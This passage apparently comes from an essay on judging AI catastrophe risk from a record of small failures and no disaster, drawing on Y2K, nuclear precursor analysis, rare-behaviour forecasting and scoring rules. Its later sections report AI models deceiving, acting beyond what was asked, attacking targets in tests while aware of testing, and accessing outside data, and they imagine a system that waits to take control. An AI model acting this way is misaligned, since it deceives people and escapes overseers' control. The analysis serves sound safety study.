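Italy and South Korea did much less to prepare for the Y2K bug than the United States or Britain and had few problems. An estimated 1.5 million small American businesses did nothing. On the first working day of 2000, the US Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer trouble, roughly as many as on a normal day. The economist John Quiggin argued in a 2005 article, *The Y2K Scare*, that for most systems it would have been better to wait and repair whatever broke.

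Defenders of the repairs reply that unprepared places had help, since software companies sold corrected versions everywhere and latecomers could copy what others had learned. Some of these countries also depended less on computers. The date fault did cause harm in Sheffield, where a hospital computer gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, and the repairs surely prevented other such failures. But the fact that unprepared places had little trouble still counts heavily against the forecasts of general collapse, because suppliers' help would have had to reach nearly every important system to prevent one.

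To give AI safeguards similar credit, we would want to compare places with and without them. There has been one accidental case. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to block help with biological weapons. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), they were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months.

No catastrophe followed, but this is a poor counterpart to Italy. If we treat the exchanges as independent trials, the rule of three excludes only risks above about 1 in 44 million per exchange. At that rate, a billion exchanges would produce about 23 disasters. Contractors doing paid work are also not a random sample of users, and few of them would have wanted a weapon. The absence of a disaster was not due to the filters, and the case shows that a safeguard can be missing while its owners believe it is working. The commentary *Anthropic's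 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Once it had, Anthropic raised an earlier risk rating.

Anthropic makes only modest claims for some of its precautions. Its report says catastrophic harm is "likely" to be mitigated in several of the cases it considers, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if a model has a pervasive, undiscovered misalignment. Outsiders have trouble checking even these claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the safety tests. She thinks companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence. Together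 with the October review, this suggests a fairly low w for the claim that safeguards have prevented a catastrophe so far.

If precautions prevented a disaster, AI would have been dangerous without them, but with them it was safer than people feared. Someone who uses the precautions to excuse a failed forecast therefore can't repeat it unchanged for the next year, unless they expect the precautions to fail or fall behind.

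Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. If 2027 passes without a disaster, people will be tempted to credit the slowdown. Their case will be stronger if they write down beforehand what they expect would happen without it.

### Luck

A forecaster who says "we were lucky" does not change the likelihood ratio, because the calculation already includes q, the chance of a quiet period without any special explanation. Luck can be the true explanation, as it probably was for the Shuttle, but forecasters should become less confident each time they appeal to it.

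Near misses are the best independent evidence that luck prevented a disaster, because they show how easily events could have gone the other way. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. In October 1962, American ships were dropping practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, dissuaded him.

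A long list of near misses without a nuclear war is evidence that the danger was real, but also that most of the incidents were less likely to lead to war than they seemed. If there were ten incidents and each had an even chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war every time was 1 in 1,024. If each had a 5 percent chance, it was about 60 percent. The public did not learn about Petrov until the 1990s, and a lack of known near misses with AI may likewise partly reflect secrecy.

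### Histories that nobody survives

If AI had killed everyone, nobody would be discussing its record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this kind of selection makes people underestimate natural disasters that can wipe out observers, such as asteroid impacts and the eruptions of supervolcanoes. ("Anthropic" here refers to the existence of observers, not to the company.)

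An earlier paper gives a version small enough to count. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, considers a giant eruption that had a 50 percent chance of happening and that a species like ours had a 10 percent chance of surviving. Imagine 1,000 planets in that position. On 500 there is no eruption. On the other 500 there is one, and observers survive on 50. That leaves 550 planets where someone can study the geological record, and on only 50 of them, or 9 percent, will they find an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. If P is the chance of the event and Q the chance of surviving it, the true chance exceeds the apparent one by a factor of

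(1 − P + PQ) / Q,

which grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

The effect almost vanishes for a disaster that kills one percent of humanity. Observers would survive on all 1,000 planets, so Q and the factor are both 1. If we count people instead of planets, Q is 0.99, and 49.7 percent of survivors would find the disaster in their past, compared with a true chance of 50 percent. Someone who predicts an AI disaster of that size therefore can't use the anthropic shadow to explain why it hasn't happened.

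On this argument, our survival would be no evidence at all about the risk of extinction. Survivors always find that they have survived, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however high the risk was. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to natural disasters. They wrote that if intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, Earth's long survival cannot rule out that a typical cosmic neighbourhood is sterilised every thousand years. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* they avoided the problem by using the ages of planets. If sterilising events were common, observers would mostly live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such events are rare. The method covers only disasters unrelated to human activity, so it can't help with AI.

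Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow makes essentially no difference, because our survival is evidence that the risk is low. We can see this by extending the count to a case where nobody knows the risk. Suppose that the chance of an eruption is 10 percent on 500 planets and 50 percent on the other 500, and that observers again survive one eruption in ten.

| Planets where | 10% risk | 50% risk | Odds of high risk |
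|---|---|---|---|
| life has just begun | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| observers survive | 455 | 275 | 0.60 |
| observers survive and find no eruption | 450 | 250 | 0.56 |
| observers survive and find an eruption | 5 | 25 | 5 |

Given that observers survived, finding no eruption barely changes the odds, from 0.60 to 0.56. This is the weakness at issue in the shadow argument. But survival had already lowered the odds from 1 to 0.60. Someone watching from a distance, safe from the eruptions, would count 250 quiet high-risk planets against 450 quiet low-risk ones and also reach 0.56. For planets with an eruption, the safe watcher would count 250 against 50 and get 5, again the same as the survivors. The evidence from survival therefore cancels the effect of taking survival as given. Thomas compares an observer on Earth with one studying it from Mars, and argues that both are in the same position as someone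 estimating a coin's bias from a long series of tosses.

Defenders of the shadow can reply that a large enough universe will contain observers somewhere whatever the risk, so the existence of observers is not evidence about the risk. If we treat ourselves as a random pick from those observers, only the small step from 0.60 to 0.56 remains. A critic will answer that we know more specifically that this planet survived, which was less likely if the risk was high. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Even if we accept the shadow, its practical effect can be limited. *A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, leaving at least millions of years, but adds that a natural catastrophe could be overdue and easy for humans to trigger.

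The dispute matters less for AI, as another of Thomas's examples helps show. If a researcher picks ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, it is no surprise that none of them died of a heart attack before 100. If the researcher instead picks ten young people who eat the diet and all of them reach 100, that is good evidence for the diet. Most people now judging AI were alive before the current systems existed and could have asked then how likely they were to survive those systems. They resemble the young people more than the centenarians, so their survival should count as evidence in the usual way.

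Without some limit of this kind, people could use the anthropic shadow to defend almost any claim about extinction. Nobody could dismiss the claim that each use of a microwave oven has a 10 percent chance of ending human life, because anyone alive to check would find a perfect safety record even if the claim were true.

Independent evidence has to come from cases where the selection effect does not apply. For impacts, astronomers can look at other planetary systems. Ćirković cites the star Tau Ceti, which may have about ten times as much cometary and asteroidal material around it as the Sun does. We can't observe AI development on other planets, but most ways in which AI might kill everyone could also go partly wrong and kill thousands or millions. Those disasters would leave survivors to observe them, so the selection effect can't explain their absence.

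## What smaller failures say about a larger one

A precursor is a smaller failure that shares some of the steps leading to the full disaster. Precursors happen far more often than disasters, and each one gives some idea of how close the disaster came. A year without incidents is less informative, because it only adds one to the count of such years.

### Precursors in nuclear power

The disaster that reactor engineers most want to prevent is core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt. It normally takes several failures in a row. An analyst starts with an initiating event, such as the loss of the pumps that feed water to the steam generators, and lists the barriers in the order the plant would need them. Emergency pumps should start. If they don't, the crew may be able to restart them by hand. If that fails too, operators can inject water directly into the reactor. Each barrier adds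 a fork to an "event tree", and core damage lies at the end of the branch where everything has failed. With F₁, F₂ and F₃ for the three failures, the chance of reaching it is

P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F₃ given F₁ and F₂).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a plant loses feedwater, its emergency pumps fail 1 time in 1,000, the crew then fails to restart them 1 time in 10, and direct injection then fails 1 time in 10. So one loss of feedwater in 100,000 would end in core damage. If the pumps fail and the crew restarts them, the analyst treats the pump failure as certain because it happened, but keeps the other two failure probabilities at 1 in 10, even though the crew succeeded. The resulting conditional probability of core damage, 1 in 100, measures how much the plant depended on its remaining barriers.

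The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how close every serious event at an American nuclear plant came to damaging the reactor core. It also analyses faults that did no harm because the broken part wasn't needed at the time, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). If an emergency generator fails its monthly test, it may have been unusable since the previous test, so analysts check whether a second generator was out for maintenance during those weeks. An event counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports that initial screening eliminated 141 of the 165 event reports plants filed that year.

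Some older events came much closer to disaster:

| Event | What failed | What held | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, 1975 | An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled all the emergency core cooling | Operators cooled the reactor with relief valves and pumps meant for other purposes | 40% |
| Davis-Besse, 1985 | The plant lost its main feedwater, and an operator error cut off the emergency supply | The crew restored the emergency supply and used an injection pump | 1% |
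| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Inspectors found corrosion in the reactor vessel's head, along with faults in the backup cooling | Nothing called on the faulty parts | 0.6% |

### The 1975 estimate and the record since

The Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, used event trees to estimate the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, but the operators noticed in time. A review committee recommended in 1978 that analysts apply the study's methods to precursors as they occurred. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in the same way at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there thought it had closed and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The NRC set up its precursor programme after the accident.

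Counting accidents doesn't settle whether the study's estimate was too low. American power reactors have run for nearly 5,000 reactor-years since 1975, which implies about 0.25 core melts on the study's estimate. There has been one, and if the estimate is right, the chance of at least one was 22 percent. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which implies one accident. There have been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the chance of three or more was 8 percent. But the Chernobyl reactor was very different from the American designs in the study. Excluding it leaves two accidents, and the chance of two or more was 26 percent.

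The precursors are much more informative. If the study was right, the conditional probabilities of all the precursors in a period should add up, on average, to no more than the number of accidents the study implies. American reactors ran for roughly 360 reactor-years from 1974 to 1979, for which the study implies 0.018 accidents. The NRC lists 29 significant precursors in those years, excluding Three Mile Island, and their conditional probabilities add up to 0.95. That is more than 50 times the study's figure and close to the one accident that happened.

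The close match is partly luck. Two events, the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California, contribute 0.70 of the 0.95. Analysts can also count the same danger twice, and an early NRC report discusses why such estimates may be too high or too low. Even if the figures for those two events were three times too high, the total would still be more than 25 times what the study implied.

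From 1980 to mid-2024 there were only 16 significant precursors, the last of them in 2002, and their probabilities of leading to core damage add up to 0.06. No American reactor suffered core damage in that time. By the rule of three, about 4,400 reactor-years without an accident exclude only risks above roughly 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year. The precursors are therefore much better evidence of improved reactor safety than the lack of accidents is.

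AI developers have plenty of small failures to study, but there is no agreed event tree for AI catastrophe. Without one, an analyst can say that a model deceived its users in a test, but can't say how many barriers to catastrophe remained or how likely each was to hold.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Extreme value theory doesn't need an event tree if there are many measurements of how close a system came to failing. Engineers use it to design sea walls against floods expected once in 10,000 years, although they may have only a century of tide records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three standard patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, each tenfold increase in the length of the record raises the expected maximum by about the same amount. If the highest tide expected in ten years is 3 metres and in a hundred years 3.5 metres, the highest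 in 10,000 years should be about 4.5 metres.

Jones, Tong and colleagues applied this to AI in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A company may test a model on a thousand queries before release, and users then send it billions. If all thousand answers are harmless, the rule of three excludes only failure rates above 3 in 1,000. But a query that got a harmless answer once might get a harmful one if asked again, so the researchers measured each query's "elicitation probability", the chance p that the model responds in the unwanted way each time it is asked.

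They converted each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), so that the highest scores should follow the Gumbel pattern. They then took the ten highest scores in the test and fitted the straight line

log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst query in a much larger set.

Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who saw no failures in the first thousand queries could therefore still expect failures as the number of queries grows.

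The main experiments used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked the forecasts against much larger sets. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating thousands of replies. In a separate experiment, they gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the top ten.

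| What they forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries that often produce the harmful content, from 1,000 tests | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer overall, from 1,000 tests | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | factor of 11 | factor of 13,000 |

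Of the worst-query forecasts, 72 percent were within a factor of ten. A minority of very bad misses raised the average error to 50, but many of those involved probabilities so small that the absolute error hardly mattered. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time. The method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve, which is useful in a safety test because underestimating a risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

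Jones and colleagues also checked answers that one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, actually generated. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one query would produce the harmful content more than half the time.

The forecasts covered query sets at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets. Going from a thousand queries to a billion means extending the line by a factor of a million, which the researchers expect to work but could not check. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask and attackers adapt to a model's refusals. Finally, the method forecasts how often a model will produce a behaviour that someone has already chosen to measure, but not how often that behaviour would lead to a catastrophe.

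### When the large disaster has a different cause

At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami was more than twice as high as the plant's defences allowed for, and it flooded emergency generators at several reactors at once. Suppose each of two generators fails in one emergency in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one emergency in 10,000. But if one emergency in 1,000 is a flood that disables both, they fail together in about one in 900, and engineers could not discover this higher rate from years of careful records of single generator faults.

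Extrapolation from small AI failures could go wrong in the same way. Inventing a legal citation and helping a terrorist are both chatbot failures, but they may have almost no steps in common. If so, we could observe millions of invented citations, or eliminate them altogether, and learn little about whether a chatbot will help a terrorist.

This is the Lucretius problem, a name that Carpenter and colleagues take from the writer Nassim Taleb. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote that a river seems enormous to someone who has never seen a bigger one. Extreme value theory partly addresses this because it predicts floods higher than any on record, but it assumes that those floods come from the same river as the recorded ones.

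Their own answer divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. One team writes detailed scenarios, which moves disasters from the third group to the second. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each scenario is and what it would cost, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams repeat the process and revise their work. In the simplest version of the model, the number of disasters and the cost of each are random, and the expected yearly loss is the average number of disasters per year multiplied by their average cost.

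A disaster that nobody has imagined can matter more than all the known accidents. Suppose the known accidents in an industry happen once in ten years and cost $1 billion each, an expected loss of $100 million a year. Someone then thinks of a disaster that has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion. It adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss, ten times as much as all the known accidents, although it probably won't happen within a single working life.

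The American government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, it described a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, including the street corner and wind direction, and asked them to estimate their losses. No such attack has occurred, but the insurers mainly had to estimate the cost, which they could do from the value of the buildings and the number of workers nearby. Estimating the likelihood is harder, and it is the likelihood of an AI catastrophe that people dispute.

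Detail can also mislead. A scenario with ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, has only an 11 percent chance of happening as written, yet a detailed story often seems more plausible than a vague one. Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to be independent of the people who write the scenarios, which should help. They expect the process to reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency. The process can uncover a neglected danger, but it can't establish that the probability attached to that danger is right.

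### When a system behaves differently once it could succeed

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. The result could be less worrying if the model would have refused to attack real targets. The institute's Robert Kirk was still concerned, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets that it had said were real.

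It would be more dangerous to make the opposite error and conclude from a lack of small failures that a large one won't happen. Imagine two systems that would both take control from people if they could. One tries whenever it sees any chance, and the other waits until it has a 95 percent chance of success. The first will make failed attempts while it is still weak, so seeing none is good evidence that we don't have a system like it. The second will look harmless until it acts, and extrapolating from small failures can't detect it because there won't be any.

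Someone who believes an AI system is behaving well only until it has a real opportunity to cause harm needs independent evidence for that belief, just as someone who credits a safeguard with preventing harm does. Otherwise, both good and bad behaviour would count as confirming the danger. Useful evidence might come from experiments that give a model what looks like a real opportunity to cause harm, or from looking inside the model for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use. Researchers still disagree about whether the behaviour of current models supports predictions of catastrophe.

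### A failure caught before release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) gives the company's account.

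In precursor analysis terms, the initiating event was a training process that produced a model with these tendencies. The barrier that held was testing before release and the company's willingness to act on the results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes further barriers, including isolated research environments, monitoring, and safeguards that block some uses. To calculate a conditional probability, we would need to know how likely those barriers were to fail if the tests had missed the problem, and how much harm the model could then have done. OpenAI's public explanation was too general for us to estimate either.

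The case still shows that current training methods can produce a very capable model that deceives people more than its predecessors did, which counts against the hope that models automatically become better behaved as they improve. It also shows that tests can catch such a model. How reassuring this is depends on the share of bad models that the tests catch. A single catch is compatible with tests that catch 90 percent of them, in which case we should expect about one missed model for every nine caught, and with tests that catch half, in which case we should expect as many missed as caught.

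A model's deceptive behavior in an alignment test is limited evidence about catastrophe. Someone who expects disaster would have predicted that some models would fail such tests, but so would someone who regards deception as an ordinary engineering fault that developers will learn to fix. If the first person had given such a failure in 2026 a 90 percent chance and the second 60 percent, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5. A reader who had thought the two views equally likely would then give the pessimist's view a 60 percent chance of being the right one. The failure would be far stronger evidence against the view that models would never deceive people in this way.

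Jackson doubts that OpenAI shelved the model for publicity, since customers were promising to switch to a competitor and investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. He does object to a private company making the decision alone. He also points to failures that OpenAI did not catch in time, including agents that targeted outside organisations and one case in which they accessed Australian government medical data. After an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. These cases are more worrying than the shelved model as signs of how close we are to a disaster, because at least one barrier had already failed.

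Withholding a model from the public also leaves the risk from using it inside the company. OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the faults. If it corrects their cause, the failed test will have made those versions safer. But if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety. If five revised versions are all still unsafe and each has an independent 10 percent chance of passing, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will pass. Passing tests that the developers had not used while making their corrections would be better evidence that they had removed the faults.

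## How to score forecasts of an event that may happen once or never

Two people can study the same record of small AI failures and no catastrophe, yet one might put the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years at 10 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. Weather forecasters can settle a disagreement like this by scoring their forecasts over thousands of days, but an AI catastrophe may happen only once or never.

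### Two ways of keeping score

Brier proposed a scoring rule for weather forecasts in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, or log score, is the negative natural log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Both scores are penalties, so lower is better.

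Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters can expect the best score by stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p. The Brier penalty they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q. The expected penalty under the log score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the penalty is again smallest at p = q.

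Some rules that look sensible are not proper. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, gives the example of the linear score, which rewards forecasters with the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Someone who believes that a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance can expect a reward of 0.82 for saying so and 0.90 for saying zero. Under this rule, anyone who thinks a catastrophe is less than 50 percent likely can expect the highest reward for saying zero.

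### What quiet years can show

The two forecasters who said 10 percent and 0.1 percent for the decade would receive these penalties:

| | Forecast of 10% | Forecast of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, no catastrophe | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| Log score, catastrophe | 2.30 | 6.91 |
| Brier score, no catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Brier score, catastrophe | 0.81 | 0.998 |

The optimist outscores the pessimist by 0.104 on the log score if the decade passes without a catastrophe, but trails by 4.6, or 44 times as much, if one occurs. The difference between two log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it gives the same information as the updating rule used earlier. If a reader began by trusting the two equally, a decade without a catastrophe lowers the probability that the pessimist is the better guide from 50 to 47 percent.

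Each additional year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence for the lower of two risk forecasts. If one person puts the risk at 1 percent a year and another at 0.1 percent, each such year favours the lower figure by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. It would take about 330 of these years to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1 (ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99)). A single catastrophe would favour the higher figure by 10 to 1, offsetting the evidence from about 250 years without one.

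If one forecast gives the event a 10 percent chance each year and another gives it 0.1 percent, 29 years without the event would favor the lower forecast by 20 to 1. For forecasts of 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent, reaching the same ratio would take about 3,300 years without the event. These figures assume that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful for AI.

The 330-year wait comes from the limits of the data, so a cleverer scoring rule would not shorten it. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) cite a statistical result called the Neyman-Pearson lemma. For a given rate of false alarms, no test is better at choosing between two fully specified hypotheses than one based on the likelihood ratio, and the log score already uses that ratio.

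Earthquake forecasters also predict rare events, but they can score forecasts for many places. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulates between 2,000 and 20,000 cells, each with an earthquake probability of 0.001, so even the smallest set should contain about two earthquakes. The paper recommends checking, before looking at the observations, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. The two AI forecasters would fail that check, since the most likely result of their decade is a move from 50 to 47 percent.

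### Why the Brier score hardly separates small probabilities

Under the Brier score, forecasting q when the true probability is p adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty, so only the distance between p and q matters. If the true risk is 0.1 percent, a forecast of 1 percent is ten times too high but adds only 0.000081. A forecast of 50.9 percent for a fair coin adds the same amount. Under the log score, the tenfold error adds about 40 times as much as the coin error.

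The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe in the decade is 3 percent. The pessimist's forecast of 10 percent is about three times too high, and the optimist's forecast of 0.1 percent is thirty times too low. On average, the pessimist would get the better log score and the optimist the better Brier score.

*The problem with the Brier score* makes the same objection using an event that happens one time in ten, for which a forecast of zero can score better than a reasonable low estimate. By the formula above, zero scores better than any forecast over 20 percent, even though it rules out an event that does happen.

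Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the log score for this subject. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, and no later success can make up for it. The Brier score has a maximum penalty, so a forecaster can recover from it.

### Grading only the disasters

People rarely check forecasts on days when nothing happens. An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. Six scientists and a government official had failed to warn the public, and in 2012 a court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it, usually without asking how many other crises those economists had predicted.

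Lerch and colleagues call the result the forecaster's dilemma. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part a good forecaster could know and a part nobody could. One forecaster used the knowable part correctly. A second ignored it and always predicted the long-run average, zero. A third, the "extremist", always added 2.5 to the correct forecast.

| Forecaster | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
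|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all the cases, the extremist scored about ten times worse than the correct forecaster, but on the highest outcomes the extremist scored better. In most of those cases the unpredictable part of the outcome happened to be large, so an honest forecast was bound to be too low. The effect disappeared when outcomes were highly predictable. It is therefore most serious in subjects where nobody can predict much, which surely include AI catastrophe.

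*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives a more everyday example. If a shop checks its sales forecasts only on days when it runs out of strawberries by noon, it will conclude that the forecasts are too low, even if they are perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who knows this has a reason to exaggerate, because nobody checks the forecasts on days when the strawberries last.

Grading forecasts only in quiet periods rewards forecasters for saying that the event won't happen. If a forecaster gives the event probability p and it doesn't happen, the log penalty is −ln(1 − p), which is zero when p is zero. In the case that gave the peso problem its name, a forecaster who had always said that the peso was safe had a perfect record in 1975, the year before Mexico devalued it.

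A single formula covers both cases. Suppose graders give disasters w times as much weight as quiet periods. Someone who believes the chance is q then does best by announcing

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

Suppose graders use a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, but give forecasts w times as much weight when a disaster follows as when none does. If w is 1, forecasters get the best expected score by announcing what they believe. If w is 10, someone who believes the chance of disaster is 1 percent gets the best expected score by announcing 9.2 percent. If graders count only forecasts followed by a disaster, the best announcement is 100 percent, and if they count only forecasts followed by quiet periods, it is zero.

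The remedy is to decide before the outcome which forecasts to grade, and then to grade all of them. Sorting forecasts by outcome causes the bias. It is safe to sort them by what the forecaster said, for example by checking how many of the events that someone called 10 percent likely happened. For quantities such as the height of a flood, some proper scores put more emphasis on extremes. These scores restored the correct ranking in the simulation, but in further tests they were generally no better than the ordinary log score at identifying the better forecast.

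### When nobody is left to keep score

Only survivors can calculate a score, so graders can score forecasts of human extinction only if it hasn't happened, even if they intend to score both outcomes. Under the log score, a forecaster who believes the risk is 10 percent and says so gets a penalty of 0.105 in every future with survivors, while one who says zero gets none. The log score is therefore no longer proper, meaning that forecasters no longer get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to apply the infinite penalty for a forecast of zero, or to collect on a bet. The ordinary rules still work for a catastrophe with survivors, although the wait may be very long.

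Some researchers would correct for this by penalizing underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because the consequences are so much worse. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reject that approach. They want forecasters to give honest probabilities and policymakers to decide afterwards how cautious to be. If graders weighted disasters ten times as heavily, forecasters who believed the risk was 1 percent would score best on average by reporting 9.2 percent. Readers would then have to undo that adjustment without knowing whether a particular forecaster had made it.

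### Predicting what another group will say

In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. They can calculate the scores as soon as both teams have answered, even for a question about the year 2100.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* why this might produce honest answers. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. The lazy answer is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and careful modelling gives 500 million. They could all win by saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always works carefully, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, their best strategy is to work carefully too.

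The method can go wrong if forecasters think the other team is biased, if they cheat by contacting it, or if everyone is lazy. It can also discourage people from using private information. A forecaster who has read an obscure foreign article has reason to ignore it if the other team hasn't seen it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 percent.

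The researchers tested the method in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people ten questions about what Covid cases, the weather, oil prices and the like would be about four weeks later. Some competed for prizes based on the true answers. Others competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in past tournaments. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't affect the chance of winning.

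The median person in the competing group scored against true answers was 0.53 standard deviations more accurate than the control group's average. The figure was 0.52 for the competing group that used reciprocal scoring and 0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against true answers.

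This is good evidence that the incentive works when careful people can find useful information, but much weaker evidence that it works for forecasts of AI catastrophe. If both teams share a mistaken belief, they can predict each other perfectly. If the true risk is 5 percent and both teams' medians are 0.5 percent, anyone who has worked out the correct answer will get a worse score for giving it.

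It also matters whose answers people are asked to predict. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that people asked to predict a random New Yorker's view on a complex question might just answer 50 percent. For long-range questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the institute asked people for their own beliefs without payment, and separately rewarded them for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. Its report relied mainly on the unpaid answers.

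### Letting a later panel decide

Forecasters can also agree to let a panel settle a question later. This is useful when the outcome may be ambiguous, for instance if people disagree about whether AI caused a war. But a forecast of the panel's verdict is about the panel's opinions as well as the event, and it is easy to misreport as a forecast of the event alone.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys several hundred experts and superforecasters about the future of AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In one question, it described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. In November 2025, the institute reported this as experts seeing a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

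Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The LEAP answers are equally hard to interpret, as two invented experts show:

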